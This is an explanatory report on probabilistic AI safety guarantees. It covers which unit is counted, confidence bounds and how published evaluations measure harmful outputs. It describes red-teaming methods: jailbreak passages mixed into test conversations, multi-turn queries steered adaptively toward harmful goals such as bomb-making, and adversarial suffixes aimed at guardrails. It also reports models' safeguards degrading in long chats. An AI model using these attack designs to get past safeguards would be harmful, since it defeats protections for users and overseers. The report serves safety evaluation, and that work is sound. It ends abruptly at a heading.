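# What an AI safety guarantee counts: requests, conversations, accounts or agent episodes

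## What a probabilistic guarantee counts

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a numerical claim about how rarely an AI system fails. It is weaker than a proof that the system never fails, which nobody can currently supply for a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word-fragment at random, using probabilities it computes). *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, methods that analyse a network's internals do not work at the size of modern models, and testers cannot access the internals of the leading commercial models. Testers therefore run the system on a sample of inputs, count the failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could be given that count.

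Anyone giving a probabilistic guarantee first has to decide which unit can fail. It could be a single answer, a whole conversation, everything one user does in a month, or a complete run of an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The same system can have a low failure rate for one unit and a high rate for another.

### The standard form

Most guarantees of this kind fit one sentence:

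> With confidence at least 1 − δ, a unit drawn at random from the distribution D fails with probability at most ε.

The *unit* is what the tester samples, such as one answer or one conversation. The reference distribution, D, sets the probability of drawing each possible unit. ε (epsilon) is the ceiling on the failure rate, so ε = 0.001 means that at most one unit in a thousand fails. δ (delta) is the maximum chance that the test gives a ceiling below the true failure rate. If a tester sets δ = 0.05 and repeats the whole test many times, with a fresh sample each time, at most 5% of the repetitions will give a ceiling that is too low.

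A probabilistic guarantee needs a judge to decide, yes or no, whether something "fails". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge an oracle and allows it to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Strictly, ε limits the rate of what the judge flags, which is the rate of harm only as far as the judge is right.

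A guarantee depends on the input distribution D as much as on the failure bound ε. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, on driving scenes and concluded that it gives incorrect or unsafe responses with at least 90% probability when the car is turning right in the rain. (This is a lower bound on the failure rate, whereas the standard form gives an upper bound.) The figure does not apply to the same model on left turns in sunshine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore lists among the requirements for any safety evaluation that its test inputs represent the inputs the system will receive in use. Without some argument linking two distributions, a test with no failures on one places no limit on the failure rate under the other.

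Published methods also differ in how they draw samples. In the work of Chaudhary and colleagues, the tester specifies a distribution over prompts in a specialised programming language, and the program draws prompts from it. Nazeri and colleagues instead fix one prompt and sample the model's random responses to it, so a unit is one response to that prompt and D is the model's distribution over responses. They object that earlier studies, which sampled prompts from datasets, concentrated on randomness in the choice of prompt and neglected randomness in the model. The objection is fair, but the two designs support different claims and neither can replace the other. A bound for one prompt applies only to that prompt, while a bound over many prompts can hold even if one of them produces a harmful reply half the time.

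With agents, the model and the environment together determine D, the distribution of runs. *BACAM* (2026), a paper on combining agent models, writes the probability of a complete run as the probability of the opening observation multiplied by the probabilities of each model action and each environment response. Replacing either the model or the environment therefore changes D. Once a system is in public use, its users supply the inputs, and nobody has written down the distribution those inputs come from.

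### Why the draws must be independent

The standard calculation assumes that the draws are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every unit comes from the same D and the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. If each unit fails with probability p, the chance that none of n units fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the units are independent.

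Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations of ten turns each and finds no failures in the 1,000 responses. Whether this rules out a true failure rate of 1% depends on whether the responses are independent. If they are, a test at that rate would find no failures only about once in 23,000 tries, so the tester could reasonably rule it out. If the ten responses in each conversation always pass or fail together, the test has only 100 independent chances to find a failure. At the same 1% rate it would find none 37% of the time, so the tester can't rule that rate out.

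Real conversations lie somewhere between these extremes. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) explains that turns are dependent because each model reply depends on everything before it, and the user's next message depends on that reply. Statisticians use the term *pseudoreplication* for treating such linked observations as separate, and the paper argues that the common tools for scoring conversations turn by turn don't account for this dependence.

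One remedy is to count larger units that don't depend on one another. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies in simulation, counts whole episodes and resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each one, so that nothing carries over. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents, rejects the usual independence assumptions because each step of an agent depends on the steps before it and because, it argues, identical instructions can produce different plans. The paper is right about steps, but its point about varying plans is much weaker, because a fixed model that repeatedly answers a fixed prompt, starting clean each time, produces the independent draws that Nazeri and colleagues rely on. The calculation therefore still holds when plans vary at random, and shared history undermines it only if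 the tester counts individual steps that share it.

Sometimes a weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough. Draws are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace already dealt cannot come up again. Among n + 1 exchangeable draws, the chance that only the last one fails is at most 1/(n + 1), because a lone failure is equally likely to land in any position. Turns within a conversation are not exchangeable, since the tenth follows nine exchanges and the first follows none, but whole conversations may be. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) treats its scripted sequences of turns as exchangeable, resamples whole sequences to compute its intervals, and limits its claim to scripts like the ones it used.

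### The exact bound and the rule of three

Given n independent draws and a count of failures, testers usually calculate ε with the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Here ε is the highest failure rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is at least δ. Testers who want a lower bound as well as an upper bound use δ/2 for each.

The method is exact in the sense that its actual confidence is never below the stated level, whatever the sample size or true rate. *CORE-RL* prefers it for this reason over simpler approximations, which fall short of their stated confidence when the true rate is close to zero, the range that matters for safety claims. However, its lower bound can be uninformative. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled a model with randomness set fairly low and saw no harmful responses, the method could give only a lower bound of zero on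 the rate of harmful responses, which is true of every system.

When there are no failures at all, the formula becomes short enough for mental arithmetic. The ceiling is the rate at which a clean record has probability exactly δ:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = δ, and so ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, this ceiling is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Three hundred clean draws support a ceiling of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Kaur applies similar reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, and judges it large enough for kinds of harm that occur about once in a hundred prompts but far too small for the rarest kinds. By the rule of three, 520 clean results give a ceiling just under 0.6%.

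Medicine has used this arithmetic for decades. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the zero-event formula for a trial of n independent patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as the method regulators use to bound the rate of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials. In both, n is the number of patients. A patient who takes ninety tablets without harm still counts once, because doses taken by the same person are not independent.

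### Four candidate units

AI has no equally obvious patient. Four units are in contention.

A **request** is one input to the model, including any history sent with it, answered by one response. A **conversation** is a series of turns that share one history, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. An **account** is everything done under one user identity over a stated period, across all its conversations. An **episode** is one complete run of an agent on a task, including all its actions and observations. Many papers call this a trajectory. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines a trajectory as the full sequence of messages in a run, including both the model's text and the tools' replies, because both influence what the model does next.

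Conversations, accounts and agent episodes each need a rule for when the whole unit has failed. Under the most common rule, one bad response is enough. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of medical self-treatment questions over three turns, uses this rule to count unsafe conversations. Its main measure, however, is the share of conversations with a safe first reply that later turn unsafe. Both are rates per conversation, but they have different denominators, so a guarantee has to state the rule as well as the unit.

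A request in a chat normally includes the earlier conversation as well as the new prompt. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the service is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. The tenth request of a chat therefore contains the nine earlier exchanges. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement and calls each request "independent and stateless", meaning that the server keeps nothing between calls. The requests are not statistically independent, because the tenth contains most of the ninth. Both companies also offer ways to store the history on their own servers, but the model still works from that history.

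According to Anthropic's documentation, the earlier replies in a request need not have come from the model, because the developer can write them. This matters for D because a tester who draws requests can include histories that the model would never have produced by itself.

The units differ even more in size for agents. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of logs from coding agents, reports that an average session contains about 10 user inputs and 70 further model calls triggered by tool outputs. (TraceLab uses "request" for everything from one user input to the final response, which this report would count as several requests.) A small number of long sessions can supply most of the requests in such a log, so a random sample of requests can look very different from a random sample of sessions. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481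 individual tool calls from its public service. The company acknowledges that this over-represented deployments that make many calls in a row, and it had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. It estimated that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, but the number of sessions with at least one such action cannot be determined from this sample.

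### One log, two arrangements

The failure rate can vary widely depending on the unit counted. Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, each with 5 conversations of 10 turns, for a total of 5,000 conversations and 50,000 responses. A reviewer finds 20 bad responses, and one bad response is enough to fail the conversation and the account that contain it.

The 20 bad responses in this log could be concentrated or scattered. In the concentrated version, all 20 fall in 4 conversations, which belong to 2 accounts. In the scattered version, each falls in a different account.

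| Unit | Number in the log | Failure rate, concentrated | Failure rate, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response (one per request) | 50,000 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Conversation | 5,000 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| Account | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% |

The rate per response is the same in the two versions, but the rate per account differs tenfold. In the concentrated log, two users received all the bad responses, and the operator could easily investigate both. In the scattered log, one user in fifty received a bad response, so the operator can't trace the problem to a few accounts. If an analyst knows only that 0.04% of responses are bad, the account rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all 20 came from one account, to 2%, if each came from a different account.

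For 20 failures in 50,000 responses, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.058% for both logs. The method assumes independent responses, and those in the concentrated log plainly are not, so the bound is not justified there. Accounts are much more plausibly independent, and applying the method to them gives upper bounds of about 0.63% for the concentrated log and 2.9% for the scattered one. The same arithmetic would apply to episodes if the conversations were agent runs of ten steps each.

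The choice among the four units depends on three questions. The first is whether a small failure rate per response or per step can become a large one over a long interaction, as *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety across many turns, argues it can. The second is how useful a guarantee over a fixed distribution of inputs remains when the model's own outputs help determine later inputs. The third is how much evidence each unit requires, given that a tester can collect 50,000 responses from only 1,000 accounts.

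## The single request as the unit

The first argument for counting single requests is that they are plentiful, since deployed models answer billions of them a day. Each request also carries its own history, so a reviewer can label the response without tracing what the user did last week. Producing requests in a laboratory takes little compute. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates that one test uses about 1,800 tokens, the word-fragments that models read and write. Half go to the request and its response, and half to an automated judge that labels the response. The 3,000 clean responses needed to support a 0.1% ceiling on the failure rate therefore take 5.4 million tokens.

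A per-request rate can also be used to estimate failures at any volume of use. If a response fails with probability p and the service expects Q requests, the expected number of failures is Q × p, so a rate of 0.04% means about 400 failures in a million requests. This formula holds even when failures cluster, although Broadwater presents it as assuming independent requests. Independence matters for the chance of seeing at least one failure and for how far the actual count may stray from Q × p. The expected count alone is often enough for an operator to compare two models or decide how many moderators to hire.

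### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of limited size can't rule out rare behaviours. A thousand clean responses rule out rates above about 0.3%, but they don't show whether a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 requests or never. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to close that gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by getting more than a yes or no from each test request, which they call a query.

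A query that a model refuses can still carry some risk. Its *elicitation probability* is the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000 and shows the behaviour once, the elicitation probability is 0.0001, and a tester who looks at one response will almost certainly record the query as safe. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses and counting how many show the behaviour. They can also pick one harmful sentence and compute the probability the model assigns to it, which takes a single pass through the model. Most of the experiments use this single-pass measure.

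Jones and colleagues then look only at the top of the distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the tiny values. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and note, for each, what share S of the test queries score at least that high. An ordinary least-squares fit through these ten points gives a straight line:

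log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They find the score that only one query in n exceeds by setting S to 1/n and solving, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting ψ back gives the highest elicitation probability they expect among n queries.

The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000, and that the fitted line passes through both. Then −log p falls by a third from the tenth-highest to the highest, which is a tenfold step. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold step, the highest probability should be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and about 1.7% among 100,000.

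The straight line is an assumption with some theoretical support. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls along a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. They regard sampling more queries as a similar kind of optimisation. The analogy doesn't prove that the Gumbel is the right choice, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

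The quantity closest to a safety claim is the *aggregate risk*, the probability that at least one of n deployment queries produces the behaviour when each gets one response:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

To forecast the chance of at least one failure in n queries, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities at random. They use measured values for ordinary queries and the fitted line for queries too rare to appear in the test set. Because the model answers each query independently, they can multiply the chances that each query doesn't cause a failure and subtract the product from one. Even if each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of only one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

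For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used only the evaluation sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

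On average, the forecasts missed the true maximum by 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These large misses occur among very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was under 0.02. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the forecast error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, while the baseline barely improved. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

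The direction of the error matters more than its size, because a forecast that is too low makes the model seem safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so this one leans towards caution. But 34% is far above the 5% that testers usually allow for δ, and the method produces a single number with no stated confidence. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make, and without them the forecast is not a guarantee in the standard form.

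Forecasts of aggregate risk did somewhat better. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude when forecasting from 1,000 queries to deployments of up to 500,000, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 full responses per query and searching them for a telltale keyword. The error in forecasting the maximum was 0.17 orders of magnitude. But with so few samples, the smallest rate they could detect was between 0.2% and 1%, so the forecasts had little room to be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

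The longest forecasts they checked reached about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They think the method would extend to billions of queries with "slightly more extrapolation", but going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six orders of magnitude, about twice the longest range they tested.

### What the probability ranges over

Other methods that count requests randomise over different things, so their figures can differ widely for the same model.

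Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), repeatedly sends one fixed prompt to one model at a fixed *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. The failure probability covers only the randomness in the model's responses to that prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter companion paper, defines reliability as one minus this probability.

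The main comparison used five prompts from each of 18 risk categories, 90 in all (the companion paper gives about 225 for the same design), with up to 100 responses per prompt. For all four models, more prompts had failed at least once after repeated sampling than after three responses each, so some prompts fail only occasionally. Sampling more responses per prompt also showed larger differences between models that had scored close together with fewer. Counting both harmful responses and failures to refuse, Broadwater calculates 19,504 incidents per 100,000 responses for Gemma 3N E4B, a small model from Google, and 1,715 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Counting only harmful responses, the figures are 5,361 and 1,262.

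Those totals are for 100,000 requests that all resemble the test prompts, which Broadwater took from a benchmark of safety and security risks. If only one request in a thousand resembled them and the rest never failed, Gemma's total would fall from 19,504 to about 20. The main comparison took 100 responses per prompt at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most probable next token, so later responses may add little to the first. Broadwater grants that repeated responses may be correlated, which would make intervals that assume independence too narrow.

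*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the chance that a model gives an acceptable answer to a given prompt, without random sampling. Its program builds a tree of partial responses. At each step it picks the unfinished response that the model is most likely to write and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. An oracle marks each complete response as acceptable or as a violation. The total probability of the acceptable responses found so far is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable answer, and one minus the total probability of the violations found so far is an upper bound. Both bounds hold with certainty at every step, and they move closer together as the tree grows.

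Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task at random from a distribution that pairs ordinary test requests with system prompts designed to break the model's restrictions. They call a prompt risky if the upper bound shows that the model violates the rule more than 10% of the time. They then apply the Clopper-Pearson method to the number of risky prompts to bound the probability that a prompt drawn from the distribution is risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy task were risky for each of five open-weight models, meaning that on those prompts the model gave out an email address from a leaked corporate archive more than one time in ten.

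This certificate can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because it counts prompts the program left undecided as not risky. On a test of insecure code, the model Qwen3-4B had 103 risky prompts, 54 safe ones and 143 undecided, so the true share of risky prompts in the sample could be from 34% to 82%. A "safe" prompt may still fail up to 10% of the time, an alarming rate for a large service. The method needs the model's next-token probabilities, and the tests capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens because the tree grows too quickly beyond that.

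Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, average over prompts and responses together. Their system uses a second model, called a guardrail, to check a language model's text as it is written. Whenever the guardrail finds a claim too risky, the system goes back to the end of the last accepted claim and tries again. To certify the system, they run it on N calibration prompts and record the guardrail's risk score for each response, a number between 0 and 1. From the average score they calculate a ceiling on the system's expected risk that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The ceiling is the smaller of two bounds, one of which closely resembles Clopper-Pearson. If every calibration response scores zero, the other becomes 1 − δ^(1/N), the same ceiling that the standard calculation gives when there are no failures.

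The inequalities in the proof bound the average risk across responses, although the theorem's wording suggests a cap on each one. A few responses can therefore score close to 1 even when the bound is low. The same guardrail also steers the writing and scores the risk, so a kind of harm that it fails to recognise will get through without changing the certificate.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose users send 1,000 different prompts equally often, and the model never fails on 990 of them but fails half the time on the other ten. With enough data and an accurate judge, the four methods would report the following.

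| Method | What varies at random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broadwater, one prompt | Responses to that prompt | 50% for ten prompts, 0% for the rest |
| Broadwater, averaged over all prompts | Responses to each prompt on the list | 0.5%, or 500 incidents per 100,000 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Prompts | 1% of prompts are risky |
| Kang and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Expected risk at most slightly above 0.5% |
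| Jones and colleagues | Queries and responses in a whole deployment | 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 requests |

All five results are correct, and a reader who saw only one could easily take it for another.

### The assumption about future requests

These are average-case methods. Their figures apply to public use only if the public's requests are independent draws from the distribution the tester used, and if attackers do not adapt to what they see. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the evaluation and deployment distributions are equal. They also describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive and warn that real ones may adjust their queries to the model's behaviour. They add that collecting test queries from a small public trial would help but would not capture changes over time.

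Testers can make the test draws independent by choosing prompts at random. They can't do this after release, because an attacker who is refused can reword the request and send it again, so that each query depends on the last response. Replaying logged conversations to test a new model raises a related problem, because the logs contain the old model's replies.

Including attacks in the test set helps only against the kinds of attack included. Wadhwa and colleagues drew from a bank of known jailbreak instructions, which their program fixed before the test began. Kang and colleagues went further and attached suffixes that an algorithm had optimised against the model under test. But the algorithm attacked the model without its guardrail, and an attacker facing the finished system could optimise against both. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of query or attack may undermine the certificate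 after release.

Adversarial requests can cause most failures even when they are a small share of traffic. If ordinary requests fail 0.01% of the time, and 1% of all requests come from adaptive attackers who succeed one time in ten, the overall failure rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the rate a test on ordinary requests would find. Testing more ordinary requests would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

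### A bound for every input

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate that caps the probability of an unwanted response for every possible input, without relying on a distribution of inputs. The paper's example is a company that wants its chatbot to discuss only one subject, such as health, even when users try to lead it away. Because a request includes the earlier conversation, this is an every-history bound, which holds whatever the model said earlier.

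The method, called VALID, adds a much smaller *guide* model, G, which Emde and colleagues train only on text about the permitted subject. The main model, L, reads the user's input x and proposes a response y of N tokens. The system then compares two probabilities: L(y|x), the chance that L would write y given that input, and G(y), the chance that the guide would write y without having seen the input at all. It releases the response only if

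L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise it asks L for another response, and after T failed attempts it declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. If L is likelier to write y than the threshold allows, the system never releases y. If L is less likely than that, each attempt produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and there are at most T attempts. In either case, the probability that the system M gives the response y satisfies

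M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The input x does not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker's prompt that makes L more likely to explain tax fraud only raises L(y|x), and the system then rejects the response. The system would release the response only if the guide also gave it a high enough probability, and the guide was not trained on text about tax fraud.

The certificate limits the probability of each single unwanted response, whereas an operator cares about the probability of getting any unwanted response at all. Emde and colleagues note that adding up the limits for all unwanted responses would bound this second probability, but the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute the sum. Instead, they check a finite collection of off-topic responses and report the largest limit among them.

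A limit on the probability of each unwanted response does not necessarily keep the total number low. For a service with ten requests a second, the paper suggests a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if the operator can tolerate one unwanted response a year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so that limit is low enough for one particular response. But if there were a million different unwanted responses, each at its limit, one request in a thousand could produce one of them, or about 315,000 a year.

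The method also makes the model somewhat less useful. In a medical question-answering test with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and one attempt per question, the system rejected 15% of legitimate on-topic responses. On a medical benchmark where the unrestricted model scored 73.4%, the certified system scored 66.7% at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. More attempts would recover some of the rejected answers, but they take more computing time and loosen the limit in proportion to their number.

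The bound is possible because the guide does not take the input into account, but this also causes mistakes. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The guide lets the answer through because it would be normal in tax advice. They also concede that such a small guide may fail to distinguish a correct statement from its opposite, so the method can keep a model on its subject without making its answers on that subject safe.

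Above all, the certificate requires a subject narrow enough to train a guide on. A hospital or a tax office may have one, but a general assistant legitimately discusses almost everything, often in the same vocabulary as the responses its developer wants to prevent. It is hard to see what text its guide would leave out.

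## The whole conversation as the unit

Some failures are visible only across a whole conversation. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot which floor a colleague works on, which month she was away, and what kind of clinic the insurer paid for someone on that floor that month. Each answer might pass a privacy check, but together they reveal her medical condition. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term *conversational risk accumulation* for cases where every turn scores below the filter's alarm threshold but the session as a whole becomes unsafe. The paper proposes scoring the session as well as each turn, using signals such as how far the topic has drifted and how much sensitive information has built up.

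Other failures can't occur without earlier turns. Isolated prompts can't test whether a model still follows a rule the user set ten messages ago. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tests this, along with whether a model chooses the right tool when a user mixes several aims and keeps track of facts the user revises.

A single request includes the earlier conversation, so a judge who reads all of it could flag the chatbot's last answer about the colleague. But the tester still needs a realistic history to put in the request. Sampling whole conversations supplies one, because the model's own replies become part of it. It also measures how likely a chat is to go wrong at any point, which a user might want to know.

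### Evidence that longer conversations go worse

Safety tests on short exchanges may not predict how a model behaves in long ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards. The statement is credible because it counts against the company's own product, but it gives no failure rates.

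Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the latest models maintained over 95% reliability in long conversations. The company based the test on real-world scenarios and chose those most likely to cause failures, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic. The announcement doesn't define "reliability". If it means the share of safe responses, the share of conversations with an unsafe response could be well above 5%.

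The improvements in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. In long single conversations where the risk became clearer over time, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. If the 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate of safe responses was at most two-thirds, and if it means percentage points, the earlier rate was at most half. Either way, the earlier system failed at least a third of these suicide and self-harm tests. That looks very different from the 95% of the previous October, probably because the test conversations were different.

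None of these figures compares the same task in short and long form. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, though for accuracy rather than safety. They split each of 600 instructions into pieces called shards. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems. One maths problem about making snowballs became five messages. The first asked the question, and the others added facts such as how many snowballs the boy makes in an hour. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

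The researchers tested 15 models, running each one ten times per instruction in each format, for over 200,000 simulated conversations in total. Every model did worse on every task when the information arrived in pieces, and the average drop was 39%. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from a single message but 46% of the time over several. As a control, the researchers gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores then averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

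Laban and colleagues also tried ending the conversation with a message that repeated all the shards. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it received the original instruction in one message. The model had all the information by then, so the earlier exchanges must have caused some of the shortfall.

In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, splitting an instruction into two shards lowered performance, and splitting it into as many as eight made no major further difference. This suggests that models do worse because they start work with incomplete information, rather than because the conversation is longer. But the experiment didn't include conversations of fifty turns or more, where the decline that OpenAI described might appear.

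Results also varied much more between repeated runs in the split format, where a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same instruction differed by 50 points on average, more than twice the gap with a single message. Setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points, so a tester who runs a scripted conversation once learns little about how it usually turns out.

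Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models do worse over several turns than in one. They also trained small models to respond to an instruction given in pieces as they would if they saw it all at once. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. The size of the drop therefore depends on the model, and testers need to measure it for each one.

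Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MTMCS-Bench*, tested five current guardrails on conversations with models that handle images as well as text. The guardrails prevented some safety failures but not all of them.

### C3LLM: drawing conversations from a graph

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee in the standard form, using a method called C3LLM. Its unit is a conversation of five user queries related to one harmful goal, such as making a toxin. The conversation fails if GPT-4o judges that any of the five responses reveals the information sought.

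The goals come from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The main experiments use 28 goals about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. Because a model will often refuse a direct request, three language models write a pool of 100 milder queries for each goal, built around a related person or book. If the goal is to build a bomb, the person might be Alfred Nobel, and a query might ask about his main contribution to history. A program then forms a graph by linking any two queries whose meanings have a similarity score between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked queries are related but not near-duplicates.

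A Markov process, a random process whose next state depends only on its current state, then picks the queries for each conversation. Here the state includes both the current query and the set of queries already used, which prevents repeats. Wang and colleagues define several rules for moving through the pool, and each rule gives a different reference distribution:

- *Random node.* The process picks each query at random from those not yet used and ignores the links. In the main experiments, each query also has a 20% chance of starting with a jailbreak, a passage designed to make the model drop its restrictions.
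- *Graph path.* The process picks the last query first and works backwards along the links, so that consecutive queries are related. In the plain version, the last query can be any in the pool. In the targeted version, it must closely resemble the harmful goal.
- *Adaptive with rejection.* The process picks the first query at random and then follows the links according to the model's replies. If the model answers, queries closer to the goal get 2.5 times the weight of the others. If it refuses, queries further from the goal get the extra weight.

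Under the adaptive rule, the five requests in a conversation depend heavily on one another because each reply affects the next query. The conversations are still independent, so the Clopper-Pearson method works unchanged. Sampling whole conversations also avoids combining separate bounds for each turn. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) finds that combining them gives exponentially weaker guarantees as turns accumulate.

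For each goal and rule, the researchers sample 50 conversations and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a conversation fails. The interval's width depends only on how many conversations are sampled and how many fail, not on the number of possible five-query sequences (about 9 billion). The table shows the median lower and upper bounds across the 40 cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random node with jailbreaks | Graph path, plain | Graph path, targeted | Adaptive |
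|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

The paper's headline result, a certified lower bound of over 70%, is the 72% for DeepSeek-R1 in the first column. It corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in 50 conversations for a typical goal. The distribution in that column is the least like a conversation of the four, and the only one with jailbreaks. A five-query conversation drawn from it has a 67% chance of including at least one. Across the other three distributions, DeepSeek-R1's highest median lower bound is 54%, which is still alarming.

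Northwest Quantum Nexus' *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, a plain-language summary by members of the research team, ranks unlinked queries as the least capable attack and adaptive queries as the most capable. The cybercrime results for Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b match this ranking. But for Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1, crude jailbreaks mixed with random queries worked better than careful steering.

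For the safest models, the results reflect the sample size more than the model. Nova Premier's interval of 0–7% is what the method gives when none of the 50 conversations fails, so a test of this size can't certify a failure rate below 7.1% for any model. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval for the chemical and biological goals was 0.1% to 10.6% under all four rules, which corresponds to one failure in 50.

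### What the intervals mean for real users

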